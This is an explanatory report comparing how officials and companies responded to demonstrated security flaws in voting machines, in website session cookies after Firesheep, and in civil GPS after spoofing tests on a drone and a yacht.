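Researchers broke into voting machines on both sides of the Atlantic in the 2000s, and officials responded differently. The Netherlands gave up electronic voting, California limited most touch-screen machines to a minor role, and Virginia twice banned machines about two months before an election. Georgia kept its paperless machines until 2019 and hasn't installed security updates statewide on their replacements. The places that acted had an alternative ready, usually paper ballots, and officials willing to ban a machine. Georgia's top election official could have withdrawn approval too, but he had approved the system himself, and legislators wouldn't pay to update it.

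### Why paper matters

A **paperless touch-screen machine** stores votes only in its own memory. If someone alters its software to move one vote in twenty from one candidate to another, the screen can still show each voter the right choice, and the total number of votes will still match the number of voters. A recount would only produce the same false results. No illness or crash alerts officials to the tampering, so they may never find out.

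With an **optical scan** system, voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them. An attacker can alter the scanner's software too, but officials can check its totals against the paper. In a **risk-limiting audit**, they count randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. The risk limit is the highest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong result. If the reported result of a two-candidate race is right, the number of ballots they need is roughly:

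ballots to check ≈ 2 × ln(1 / risk limit) / margin²

An audit with a risk limit of 5 per cent checks about 600 ballots when the margin is 10 percentage points, whether a hundred thousand people voted or ten million. With a margin of 2 points, it checks about 15,000. If the reported result is wrong, the audit will usually grow into a full hand count.

### From leaked code to a chess-playing voting machine

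In early 2003 the activist Bev Harris found software for voting machines made by Diebold, a large American manufacturer, on an unprotected website. Four computer scientists published an analysis of it that July. They included Dan Wallach of Rice University and Tadayoshi Kohno, who later worked on the defibrillator and car research. Working only from the code, they found that a voter could make a counterfeit access card and vote repeatedly, and that the encryption key was written into the program. Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that the researchers had ignored election procedures. Reviews commissioned by Maryland confirmed serious problems, but the state kept the machines and added safeguards.

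In December 2005 Ion Sancho, who ran elections in Leon County, Florida, let the Finnish programmer Harri Hursti tamper with the memory card of a Diebold optical scanner. Hursti loaded the card with five extra votes for "yes" and minus five for "no". These added up to zero, so nothing looked wrong when the scanner reported its starting totals. Eight people then voted on whether the system could be hacked. Two voted yes and six voted no, but the scanner reported seven yes and one no. The paper ballots still showed the true result, so a hand count would have exposed the fraud.

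Ariel Feldman, Alex Halderman and Edward Felten of Princeton University attacked a paperless Diebold touch-screen voting machine in September 2006. Someone with about a minute's access could install a program that moved votes between candidates and altered the machine's logs and counters to match. They also built a virus that spread between machines on the memory cards election workers used. Diebold again said the researchers had tested old software and ignored normal safeguards.

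The following month, a Dutch campaign group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp demonstrated an attack on a Nedap machine on national television. About 90 per cent of Dutch voters used Nedap's machines. By replacing the chips that held the machine's program, the campaigners could make it report any result. They also programmed one to play chess, after its supplier had doubted that anyone could. The display's radio signals changed when it showed an accented letter, as in the name of the Christian Democrats' party, so a listener several metres away could detect some votes.

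The Dutch government first tried narrow fixes. It had the Nedap machines' chips checked and the machines sealed. About three weeks before the November 2006 election, it also withdrew approval from another company's touch-screens, whose radio signals carried further than those of the Nedap machines. This affected Amsterdam and other cities. In September 2007 an official committee recommended a return to paper, and the government withdrew the rules under which it had approved voting machines. In May 2008 it settled on paper ballots marked in pencil and counted by hand, an architectural fix that removed software from the vote altogether.

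### California's review of 2007

Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state, the official in charge of elections, in January 2007. Harmon (2007), in *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review*, reports that she had beaten her predecessor after attacking him for approving a Diebold system that the state had earlier banned. The law required her to review voting systems periodically and let her withdraw approval from any she found defective, which is called **decertification**. No county may use a system without approval. A withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away, so she had to decide by 3 August for it to apply to the presidential primary on 5 February 2008.

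Bowen hired the University of California. Its lead investigators, Matt Bishop and David Wagner, recruited experts from around the country. Some teams, whose members included Wallach, Feldman and Halderman, read the source code. Others, known as red teams, tried to break in. According to Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Bishop complained that the study didn't start until mid-June, had to end on 20 July, and received some documents only a week before the end.

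The red teams still broke into all three systems they tested, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* quotes their finding that someone could attack Sequoia's machines "without any knowledge of the source code". The source code teams found out why the attacks worked. *California source code study results* (Rubin, 2007) quotes their conclusions that Diebold's protections could not guarantee a trustworthy election and that many attacks on Hart's system would be extremely hard to detect. Felten noticed that the three companies had made many of the same mistakes, such as using encryption keys that nobody could change.

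The makers objected that the tests were unrealistic. Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams deliberately ignored procedures that counties might use to protect the machines. At a hearing on 30 July, a Sequoia executive said the review proved only that someone can attack any computer after removing it from its normal surroundings. Stephen Weir, president of the county election officials' association, thought the review had more to do with headlines than science.

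The objection was partly fair, since the tests could not measure how often an attacker would get past locked doors and poll workers. But Matt Blaze, who led the review of Sequoia's code, answered that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' own security didn't work, which left the procedures to provide nearly all the protection. A later test of a fourth system suggested that those procedures were weak too. The testers removed its tamper-evident seals with household chemicals and simple tools, and could put them back without leaving a trace. They also opened one lock with a common office item.

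Bowen announced her decision 15 minutes before the deadline. She decertified all three systems and immediately approved them again with conditions. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* lists these:

- Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touch-screens only for early voting and, on election day, one per polling place for voters with disabilities.
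- Officials had to count every vote cast on those touch-screens by hand. They could do this because California already required touch-screens to print a paper record.
- Hart's touch-screens could stay in wider use, with tighter security and audits.
- Counties had to reinstall the software on every system, block unneeded ports, and use no modem or wireless connections.

The ban on the three systems was therefore brief, and most of the lasting change came from the conditions Bowen imposed. She could do so without leaving millions of people unable to vote because at least two-thirds of California's 8.9 million voters had already used paper in November 2006.

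A fourth system, the InkaVote Plus, lost its approval before it was tested. Its maker, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), supplied it to Los Angeles County. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* records that Bowen asked for the system on 26 March and set a final deadline of 11 May. ES&S did not deliver everything until 26 June, too late for the university's teams to test it. Schneier had worried that makers could avoid embarrassment by stalling, but ES&S's system lost its approval because of the delay. Other experts then tested the system and found serious flaws. In January 2008 Bowen approved it again for limited tasks, such as warning voters who had marked too many candidates, but barred counties from using it to count official votes.

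The review was unusual because Bowen, who ordered it, also had the power to act on it. She already distrusted the machines, so the review probably mattered more for giving her evidence that could withstand objections from makers and counties than for changing her mind.

### Virginia bans machines twice

Virginia's election officials asked the state's technology agency to test a paperless machine called the WINVote after it malfunctioned in the November 2014 election. The testers got in through its wireless network, which had the password "abcde", and altered votes. The state's elections board banned it in April 2015, eight weeks before a primary, and about 30 counties and cities had to find replacements. The maker could not fix the machines because it had gone out of business.

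In July 2017 the organisers of the DEF CON hacking conference let visitors attack voting machines, and the visitors broke into several within hours. Virginia then retested its own equipment. In September, 60 days before an election for governor, the state elections board banned the remaining paperless touch-screens, which 22 counties and cities used. State law already required counties to replace them by 2020, so DEF CON brought the change forward by about three years at most.

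### Why Georgia still hasn't installed the update

Georgia introduced paperless Diebold machines statewide in 2002 and kept using them despite the demonstrations of the next few years. In 2018 Halderman, by then at the University of Michigan, showed a federal court how malicious software could change votes on one. The next spring the legislature voted to replace the machines, and the judge, Amy Totenberg, then barred the state from using them after 2019.

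The new system, made by Dominion, cost $107 million. Voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot with a QR code (a square barcode) and a list of their choices. Scanners read the QR code to count the votes.

In the same lawsuit, the court gave Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University access to the new equipment. Their most serious finding, according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer, was that an attacker could spread malicious software from a county's central election computer to every touch-screen in the county. Totenberg sealed their 96-page report, but in June 2022 CISA published a federal advisory based on it, *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*. CISA said officials should reduce the risks "as soon as possible", though it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an election.

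Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to assess the findings. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) concluded that the attacks were impractical in a real election. When both reports became public in June 2023, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said MITRE's report showed that the state's elections were secure. But MITRE assumed that election officials would keep outsiders away from the equipment. After the 2020 election, officials in one Georgia county let technicians hired by Donald Trump's allies copy the software.

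Dominion has since released several updates. Groves (2026), in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*, reports that Georgia has not installed them statewide, though it installed a smaller software change in 2020. In 2023 officials said they couldn't practically update the machines before the 2024 presidential election, and tested an update in a few counties instead. For a statewide update, technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of touch-screens and thousands of scanners, at an estimated cost of $15 million. Legislators never provided the money because they planned to replace the system within a few years.

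Researchers including Halderman found another flaw in 2022, in Dominion's scanners. The scanners shuffle ballot records to hide the order in which people voted, but the shuffling can be undone. In August 2026 Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, announced that he had used an AI assistant and public records to work out with fair certainty how more than 2,200 Georgians had voted in the May primaries. The flaw doesn't let anyone change votes, but Georgia's constitution guarantees a secret ballot. Many other places have installed an update that reportedly fixes the flaw, according to CBS News' *Voting equipment flaw could link Georgia voters to their ballots, experts say*.

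Georgia responded with a narrow fix. Raffensperger's office told counties to withhold the records that Springer used, and began working to scramble the rest before publishing them. This stops outsiders from using his method, but the scanners still record the order.

In August, State Election Board member Salleigh Grubbs proposed a rule to force the update. The board rejected it, partly because some members doubted they had the authority. In late September it voted 3–2 for a resolution that only urged the secretary of state to act. Three days later Ben Adida, an election security expert, told the board that an update days before a major election could cause bigger problems.

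Georgia held its November 2026 elections without the update, and Bunch and Groves (2026) reported in *Georgia's new secretary of state vows to ‘take politics out’* on 19 November that the state still hadn't installed an update. Raffensperger's successor, Penny Brown Reynolds, takes office on 11 January 2027. Georgia must stop counting votes by QR code by 1 January 2028. Legislators moved that deadline from July 2026 because they had no replacement. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028* (2026) reports that a committee must recommend a new system by late January, and that buying one would take another four to six months. The law steers the committee towards ballots that voters mark by hand. Reynolds, who must approve any new system, said during her campaign that she preferred machines because she thought hand-marked ballots were less accurate.

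### How much does Georgia's paper protect it?

Raffensperger's best argument is that the new machines print paper ballots. Officials can count the printed names by hand, as they did across the state after the 2020 presidential election, and find out whether a scanner miscounted the QR codes. This is a large improvement over the machines of 2002.

However, malicious software in a touch-screen could print the wrong name on a ballot as well as the wrong code. A hand count would then confirm the false result, unless enough voters had noticed the error before handing in their ballots. Halderman and colleagues tested whether voters would notice in 2020, using altered machines in a mock polling place. Only 40 per cent of participants looked at their printed ballots, and fewer than 7 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. A voter who marks a ballot by hand doesn't have this problem.

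### What explains the difference?

| Place | Warning before the next election | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2006 | About three weeks | Paper, or another maker's machines | One maker's touch-screens banned; all voting machines gone by 2008 |
| California, 2007 | Six months | Paper, already used by most voters | Tested systems approved again with conditions |
| Virginia, 2015 | Eight weeks | Paper and scanners, or borrowed machines | WINVote banned |
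| Virginia, 2017 | 60 days | Paper and scanners | All remaining paperless touch-screens banned |
| Georgia, since 2022 | Five months before the first election after the advisory | Emergency paper ballots, or a software update | No statewide security update by November 2026 |

An approaching election can't explain Georgia's delay by itself. Virginia replaced machines with less warning, although only in some counties, while Georgia uses one system in all 159 of its counties. The argument that it was too late was reasonable in September 2026, but Georgia had known about the flaws for more than four years. In California the calendar had the opposite effect, because the six-month rule gave Bowen a deadline for deciding.

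Legal power doesn't explain the difference either. Georgia's secretary of state decides which systems counties may use, as Bowen did. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia midterms will decide who OKs how people vote* (2026) reports that no new system can go into use without that official's approval. The election board members who wanted the update couldn't order it, and the lawsuit didn't lead to an order because Totenberg ruled in 2025 that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

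Politics mattered more. Bowen had campaigned against her predecessor's machines, so she risked little by finding flaws in them. Raffensperger had approved Georgia's machines himself and had spent years defending them against Trump's false claims that they had switched votes in 2020. He may have feared that an urgent update would seem to confirm those claims, though this is a guess. Dutch and Virginian officials banned machines without having campaigned on the issue.

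Cost is the best-documented reason for Georgia's inaction, and it depended largely on what could replace the machines. California could move its remaining touch-screen voters to a method most people already used, and the Dutch needed only paper and pencils. Georgia had to pay either for technicians to visit every machine or for a new system, and each plan gave legislators a reason not to fund the other.

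## Did Firesheep make websites encrypt everything?

Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, on 24 October 2010. It let people take over the accounts of strangers on the same Wi-Fi network, and Butler and Gallagher wanted it to push websites into encrypting all their traffic. Within five months Facebook and Twitter offered full encryption as an option, and Firesheep probably hurried both. But Twitter didn't make it the default until 2012, and Facebook didn't finish doing so until 2013. Most of the web switched later, mainly for other reasons.

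### Why an encrypted login page wasn't enough

Browsers and websites exchange pages using HTTP, which sends everything as readable text. **HTTPS** is the encrypted version. In 2010 many large sites used HTTPS for the login and HTTP for the rest of the visit.

After checking the password, a site sends the browser a **session cookie**, a code that the browser returns with every later request. The site treats whoever presents the code as the logged-in user. In **session hijacking**, an attacker copies the code and can then read the user's messages and post in their name without knowing the password.

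On an open Wi-Fi network, any laptop in range can pick up everyone else's traffic. Encrypting only the login page therefore protected the password but exposed the session cookie, which was nearly as useful to an attacker, for as long as the user kept browsing.

Users could do little to protect themselves. In *Firesheep, a day later*, a post on Butler's blog, he and Gallagher explained that Twitter, Amazon and many other sites didn't properly end a session when the user logged out, so a stolen cookie still worked. Avoiding Facebook on public Wi-Fi didn't help either, because if a news site displayed a Facebook "Like" button, the browser sent Facebook the user's cookie. Even some sites that encrypted every page leaked cookies, because they hadn't told the browser to send cookies only over HTTPS. When a user typed the address without "https://", the browser's first request sent the cookie unencrypted.

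### What Firesheep added

The attack predated Firesheep. Errata Security released a pair of session-hijacking tools, Ferret and Hamster, in 2007. Mike Perry released Cookie Monster in 2008, and Azim Poonawala released FBController, which targeted Facebook, around May 2009. Butler and Gallagher wrote that very little changed after each release, and that mostly technical people used the tools.

Firesheep made the same attack easy for anyone. According to codebutler's *Firesheep* (2010), a user connected to a busy open network and clicked a button marked "Start Capturing". When someone nearby visited a site that Firesheep recognised, their name and photo appeared in a sidebar. Double-clicking the name logged the user in as that person.

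People downloaded Firesheep more than 129,000 times in just over a day. By December the total was 919,997, according to Butler and Gallagher's talk *Firesheep* (2010). That figure doesn't measure how many people hijacked an account, and the tool didn't work on every computer. When Krebs on Security (2010) tested it on a home network, it captured only logins from the computer running it. Robert Graham of Errata Security suggested that some wireless adapters pass on only their own computer's traffic. A reader then reported from a Starbucks that he had access to six Facebook accounts.

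Butler said websites had ignored their responsibility to users for too long, and he hoped Firesheep would lead people to demand better. He proposed judging it by how many sites adopted proper security, and thought it would truly succeed only when it no longer worked at all.

### How long did encryption stay optional?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | Google makes HTTPS the default for Gmail |
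| 24 October 2010 | Butler and Gallagher release Firesheep |
| 26 January 2011 | Facebook announces HTTPS as an option |
| 15 March 2011 | Twitter adds an "Always use HTTPS" setting |
| 13 February 2012 | Twitter announces HTTPS as the default |
| November 2012 | Facebook starts making HTTPS the default, beginning with North America |
| 31 July 2013 | Facebook says HTTPS is the default for all users |

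Encryption was therefore optional for 11 months at Twitter. At Facebook it was optional for about 22 months before the company began to switch people over, and the switch was complete at 30 months.

An optional setting protects only people who know about the danger and find the right menu. On the day Facebook announced its HTTPS option, SiliconANGLE's *Facebook Finally Adds HTTPS, but Still Broken* (2011) argued that the company should turn it on for everyone, because most people wouldn't hear about it. In April 2011 the security company Sophos published an open letter asking for the same thing, as Cluley recalled in *Facebook (finally) turns on HTTPS secure browsing by default*.

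Facebook's own figures support the critics. *Secure browsing by default* (2013) reports that about 35 per cent of users had adopted secure browsing before the company started switching users over. That's a lot of people for a security setting, but it left almost two-thirds exposed nearly two years after Firesheep.

The company gave several reasons for the delay. Browsers won't display unencrypted content inside an encrypted page, so the makers of games and other apps that ran inside Facebook had to move to HTTPS too. Facebook gave them 150 days. Some mobile phones and phone networks couldn't handle HTTPS properly. Encryption also slowed the site down for people far from its servers, because setting up a new secure connection took two extra round trips between the browser and the server:

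added delay = 2 × round-trip time

A round trip to Facebook's data centre in Oregon took 20 milliseconds from Vancouver, so a user there would wait an extra 40 milliseconds and probably not notice. From Jakarta the round trip took 300 milliseconds, which made the extra wait 600 milliseconds. Facebook reduced the delay by placing equipment closer to users and by reusing details from earlier connections, which cut the extra round trips from two to one.

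These were real obstacles, but Gmail had shown that full encryption was affordable for a very large service. Esguerra quoted Google's report that the switch required no additional machines and used less than 1 per cent of its front-end servers' processing power. Gmail was probably an easier case than Facebook, which had many outside apps. Still, Facebook could make almost all of the repair itself, without mailing USB drives to customers or asking them to bring in their cars, and it took two and a half years.

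### Did Firesheep cause the change at Facebook and Twitter?

FBController, an earlier tool, exploited the same flaw in Facebook, which then went about 20 months without offering full encryption. Facebook offered it three months after Firesheep's release. By then, far more people knew about the flaw and could exploit it.

Facebook's stated reasons are also consistent with Firesheep's influence. Its announcement, which PogoWasRight partly reposted, recommended HTTPS to people who often used Facebook in coffee shops, airports, libraries or schools, the places where Firesheep worked best. Twitter (2011) likewise stressed unsecured Wi-Fi when it introduced its HTTPS setting.

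But Facebook had a more urgent reason to act that January. During the uprising in Tunisia, somebody was stealing Facebook passwords on a huge scale. By 5 January, "an entire country's worth of passwords" was at risk, according to an account of the company's response quoted in Willison (2011). Facebook encrypted passwords when users sent them but delivered the login page over HTTP, so anyone who controlled the network could alter the page to copy passwords before they were encrypted. Facebook reportedly used HTTPS in its response to the crackdown before offering it to everyone, according to eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*.

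The events in Tunisia may therefore explain why the option appeared in January rather than later in the year. They can't explain why Facebook's announcement focused on coffee shops, although a company might prefer not to mention a government. Facebook said in 2013 that its teams had worked on default HTTPS "for years", but that doesn't show whether they began before Firesheep.

Twitter was under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and had accused it of poor security after hackers gained administrative control of the service in 2009. The FTC finalised a settlement on 11 March 2011, four days before Twitter introduced its HTTPS setting. The timing is weak evidence that the settlement prompted the change, because Twitter had agreed to the terms the previous June and the case was about how it protected its staff's accounts, not about cookies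 on public Wi-Fi.

Senator Charles Schumer's request was much more relevant. Shortly before Twitter's announcement, he wrote to Amazon, Yahoo and Twitter asking them to make HTTPS the default to protect people on public Wi-Fi, as Sabah Daily's *Twitter adds option to always use HTTPS* (2011) reported. Firesheep may have prompted his letters, which would make them part of its effect and not a rival explanation.

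Twitter had already switched to default encryption, and Facebook was more than six months into its rollout, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance began in June 2013. The disclosures therefore can't have started either company's move.

There is therefore reasonably good evidence that Firesheep hastened the optional encryption settings. The evidence is weaker for encryption by default, since Facebook's default came much later and depended on engineering work that would have taken time regardless of public pressure.

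### What persuaded the rest of the web?

Five years after Firesheep, most page visits in Chrome were still unencrypted. Google publishes the share that use HTTPS, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 30 to 45 per cent in 2015, when the series began. There is no comparable figure for 2010. The share reached 95 to 99 per cent around 2020 and has barely risen since.

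The risk Firesheep demonstrated applied mainly to sites with accounts to steal. When a reader asked Brian Krebs in 2010 why his own security blog used HTTP, he replied that visitors were only reading words and stories, so there was little to protect. Google later gave the owners of such sites a different reason to encrypt, pointing out that an attacker on the network can insert malicious content into any unencrypted page.

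Encryption also became cheaper. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, which lets browsers check that they have reached the genuine site. Let's Encrypt, a certificate provider sponsored by Chrome, began issuing them free and automatically in 2015. Browser makers also made it more embarrassing not to encrypt. In September 2016 Google (2016) announced that from January 2017 Chrome would label HTTP pages that asked for passwords or credit card details "not secure", and that it planned to label all HTTP pages eventually. More than half of desktop page loads already used HTTPS by then, so the labels can't have caused the first part of the rise. Snowden's disclosures probably contributed too, but the published percentages don't separate the causes.

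*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that Chrome now prompts all users by default before opening a public site without HTTPS. The older label appeared only after the browser had connected, when an attacker might already have seen or changed the traffic. Chrome had offered the new warning as an option since 2022, so this setting too took about four years to become the default.

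Users can still click through Chrome's warning or turn it off. It doesn't appear for private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because their owners can't easily get certificates. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no warning in a given week. Safari, Firefox and Edge offer similar warnings, but only as options, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*.

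### Was it right to release a ready-made attack tool?

The day after Firesheep's release, Fratto (2010) called the release irresponsible in *Releasing Firesheep*. He had long supported full disclosure and agreed that websites should fix the problem. But session hijacking had previously taken some skill, and he had needed only three minutes to install Firesheep and take over his wife's Facebook session. Most users had no practical defence. He contrasted Butler with Dan Kaminsky, who found a serious flaw in the internet's address system in 2008 and worked with the affected software makers on a fix before the problem could spread. Fratto expected more hijacking and doubted that websites would do anything about it.

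Fratto acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with Kaminsky, which is that the websites already knew about their flaw and were ignoring it, so a private warning would have told them nothing new. Butler made this his main defence in codebutler's *Firesheep, a week later*. He wrote that similar tools had existed for years and that companies such as Facebook and Twitter had knowingly left their users at risk. He thought people should question the ethics of that decision instead. He said that attacking people was plainly wrong, but rejected the idea that a tool could turn innocent people evil.

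This doesn't fully answer Fratto, because someone who would never have learned to use Hamster might well double-click on a classmate's photo. The Harvard Crimson (2010) argued that Firesheep was worse in college classrooms and libraries, where people knew each other, than in coffee shops. Firesheep also spread faster than one of the best defences against it, HTTPS Everywhere, an add-on that makes the browser use encryption where a site offers it. Esguerra counted more than 50,000 new users of HTTPS Everywhere in the first days after Firesheep's release, well below the number of Firesheep downloads in little more than a day.

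Fratto was wrong that the websites would do nothing, but users were more exposed for months or years before the websites improved. It's hard to say how much harm that did. Another developer released Idiocy, a tool that hijacked Twitter accounts and posted a warning from them, and a week after Firesheep's release Butler found fewer than a dozen such posts. But someone who used Firesheep just to read another person's messages would have left nothing for him to find.

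## Why did hijacking a drone and a yacht change so little about GPS?

In 2012 and 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to bring down a drone and steer a yacht off course. Other researchers took up the problem, but GPS satellites still send civilian users nothing that proves a signal is real. Facebook could encrypt its whole site because it ran its own servers, but no single organization controls all of GPS. The US military runs the satellites, hundreds of companies make the receivers, and billions of people use the signals for free.

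### How a receiver works out where it is

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position, the time and a code of its own. The receiver generates a copy of the code and slides it back and forth in time until it matches the incoming one. The size of the shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, and multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance. Receivers have cheap clocks, so every distance is wrong by the same amount:

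measured distance = true distance + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock

A GPS receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to work out the three coordinates of its position and the error in its clock. Finding the clock error also gives it very accurate time, which is why phone networks, stock exchanges and power companies use GPS. An error of one microsecond in the timing of a signal changes the measured distance to the satellite by about 300 metres.

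**GPS spoofing** means sending counterfeit signals so that a receiver reports a false position or time. The military encrypts its own GPS signals, but the government publishes the full format of the civil ones so that anyone can build a receiver. This also lets anyone build a transmitter that sends the same codes. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland* (2012), the record of a July 2012 hearing, Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas team, compared civil signals to Monopoly money because they have a detailed design but no protection against forgery.

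### How a spoofer takes over a receiver

A team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had shown by 2002 that a signal simulator, a piece of test equipment, could fool a GPS receiver. But a simulator's signals don't line up with the real ones, so the receiver may lose its lock on the satellites or its clock may jump, and a simple check could detect either.

Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, described a subtler device. They had asked four makers of high-quality receivers about spoofing. All four knew of the vulnerability, none had added even basic defences, and they doubted that the threat was serious. The researchers decided to build a spoofer to find out how hard it was. It takes over a receiver in four steps:

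1. It receives the real signals and calculates what they look like at the target's antenna.
2. It sends copies that match them to within a few metres, at first too weak for the target to notice.
3. It raises the power until the copies are slightly stronger than the real signals, and the target starts to follow them.
4. It gradually shifts the timing of the copies, and the target's reported position or time moves with them.

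The targeted receiver never loses its signal, so nothing triggers an alarm. Some receivers reject any satellite whose measured distance is inconsistent with the others, but the spoofer shifts all the distances consistently, so they pass this check.

The spoofer's parts cost between $1,000 and $2,000. The software was harder, but Humphreys estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew enough to develop a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year of dedicated work. The team did its early tests through cables or inside shielded enclosures, because broadcasting false GPS signals is generally illegal. By early 2012, no civil receiver tested in the laboratory had withstood the attack, according to Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys.

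### A drone at White Sands

In February 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for civilian drones in ordinary airspace by 2015. That month Humphreys's laboratory asked the Department of Homeland Security whether someone could hijack a drone by spoofing. The department was preparing GPS tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and agreed to include a drone if the university supplied the drone, equipment and staff.

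The team tested an unmodified $80,000 miniature helicopter of a type that police used. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that on 19 June they put the spoofer on a hilltop 620 metres away while the drone hovered about 60 feet up. The false signals made the drone's computer calculate that it was rising, so it descended. A safety pilot took over when the drone was about 10 feet above the ground.

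The drone got its height from an altimeter rather than GPS. But its software still used GPS for vertical speed, and a false speed was enough to make it dive. So a second sensor doesn't necessarily protect a drone if its software combines the readings without checking them against each other.

The team claimed only short-term control. An attacker could crash the drone much more easily than fly it to a chosen place, which would require knowing its true position to within metres at every moment and predicting how its autopilot would react. Humphreys told Congress that he wasn't "terribly worried" about the small drones then flying, but was worried about heavier ones that might follow without a fix.

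### A yacht in the Mediterranean

A year later the captain of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, let the team try the spoofer at sea. UT Austin says the test took place in international waters about 30 miles off Italy, with the briefcase-sized spoofer on the upper deck.

*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes an attack designed to look like an ocean current. The false signals showed the yacht drifting sideways at half a metre per second, and the captain steered the other way to compensate. On the bridge display the yacht stayed within its 200-metre safety margin while it was actually leaving its course. At that rate it took only about seven minutes to go 200 metres off course. Because the yacht was travelling at roughly 15 knots, the captain had to change its heading by less than four degrees. The team then increased the drift to two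 metres per second, and after about 700 metres let the yacht continue parallel to its intended route.

The crew knew about the test and still couldn't detect the changes of course, according to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*. Bhatti and Humphreys also ran the ship's recorded data through their own detector, which compared the GPS position with the one they expected from the ship's heading and speed. It missed the slow stage of the attack but caught the fast stage in time in four of five trials, which differed only in when the checks began. They doubted that any detector using a ship's normal instruments could catch the slow attack in time.

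A real accident in 1995 had already changed ships' equipment, but not in a way that protects against spoofing. A cable came loose from the GPS antenna of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, and its navigation system switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The crew didn't notice, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off course and ran aground near Nantucket. Makers then changed their systems to warn crews more clearly when GPS fails, and ships began to carry a spare GPS unit as standard. During a spoofing attack, GPS doesn't appear to fail, and the spare receives the same false signals.

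### What Humphreys asked Congress for

At the July 2012 hearing, a month after the drone test, Humphreys asked Congress to require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational drones heavier than 18 pounds, and spoof-resistant equipment wherever GPS matters to critical infrastructure. A system would count as spoof-resistant if it withstood or detected four standard attacks in a laboratory. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security to fund a cryptographic signature in a civil GPS signal, which receivers could check to confirm the signal was genuine.

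Humphreys seemed to have a good chance of getting the problem fixed. The chairman, Michael McCaul, said he intended his committee to fix it, and Humphreys had told his university's alumni magazine that the FAA would have to address it before 2015 (Schraeder, 2012, *UT Professor Warns Congress About Drone Hacking*).

None of the three requests has been met in the form he proposed. The FAA's rules for commercial drones under 55 pounds, which took effect in 2016, rely mainly on the pilot keeping the drone in sight and don't require spoof-resistant navigation. For critical infrastructure, the government has mostly published voluntary advice, including a 2024 set of best practices from the Department of Homeland Security. The third generation of GPS satellites still offers civilian users no protection against spoofing, according to *Summary of Testimony of Lisa Dyer* (2026). Dyer runs a trade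 association for companies that make GPS satellites and receivers.

The hearing had already shown why progress would be difficult. Humphreys said that the FAA's expertise was in safety, not security, and that he wanted some agency to take responsibility for the problem. The Department of Homeland Security, which had authorised his test, declined to testify, and its officials told committee staff that domestic drones were not part of its mission.

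The drone industry expected technology to solve the problem. According to a statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux*, the military's anti-spoofing equipment would pass to civilian drones in the coming years. Humphreys had told Congress that this wasn't practical because the equipment was bulky, expensive and restricted to authorised users.

### Why Europe has a signed signal and the United States doesn't

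A signature would not have required replacing everyone's receiver. Humphreys compared it to the watermark in a banknote, which people can check or ignore. It might not have required new satellites either, because the newer civil signals had room for 64 types of message and used only 15. His team thought operators could add signed messages to the signals of satellites already in orbit. As an interim step, the FAA could have signed the signals of its own satellite service that corrects GPS errors, because it generates them on the ground. FAA officials had already resisted that idea by 2008.

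But Shepard and colleagues wrote in 2012 that none of the proposals had made progress because nobody had set aside money for them. Changing the signals is also slow. An experienced observer quoted in the 2008 paper said that "signal definition inertia is enormous". Humphreys said a stronger type of signature, embedded in the satellites' codes, would take several years to design and approve, and the design of the first eight third-generation satellites was already frozen.

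Europe added authentication to Galileo, its satellite navigation system, and declared the service operational in July 2025. Europe was still testing early Galileo satellites in 2012, and a civilian authority controls the system. The US military controls GPS and has its own encrypted signals, so it would have to pay for a protection that mainly benefits other people. This probably explains part of the difference, though no official has given it as the reason.

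Dyer says Galileo's authentication helps only in "certain use cases". It makes spoofing harder, but only if the receiver checks the signature, and an attacker can still record real signals and replay them with a delay. Psiaki and Humphreys note in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that replay could work even against encrypted military signals.

### The long argument over a backup

Another way to protect users is to give them a source of position and time that doesn't depend on GPS. A 2001 government study had warned that civil GPS could be disrupted, including by spoofing. Yet in 2010 the Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, a network of land-based radio transmitters that was the only widespread radio backup. That October, Humphreys (2010) presented *Spoofing Civil GPS-Based Timing* to the government's GPS advisory board, so officials had heard his case well before the drone test.

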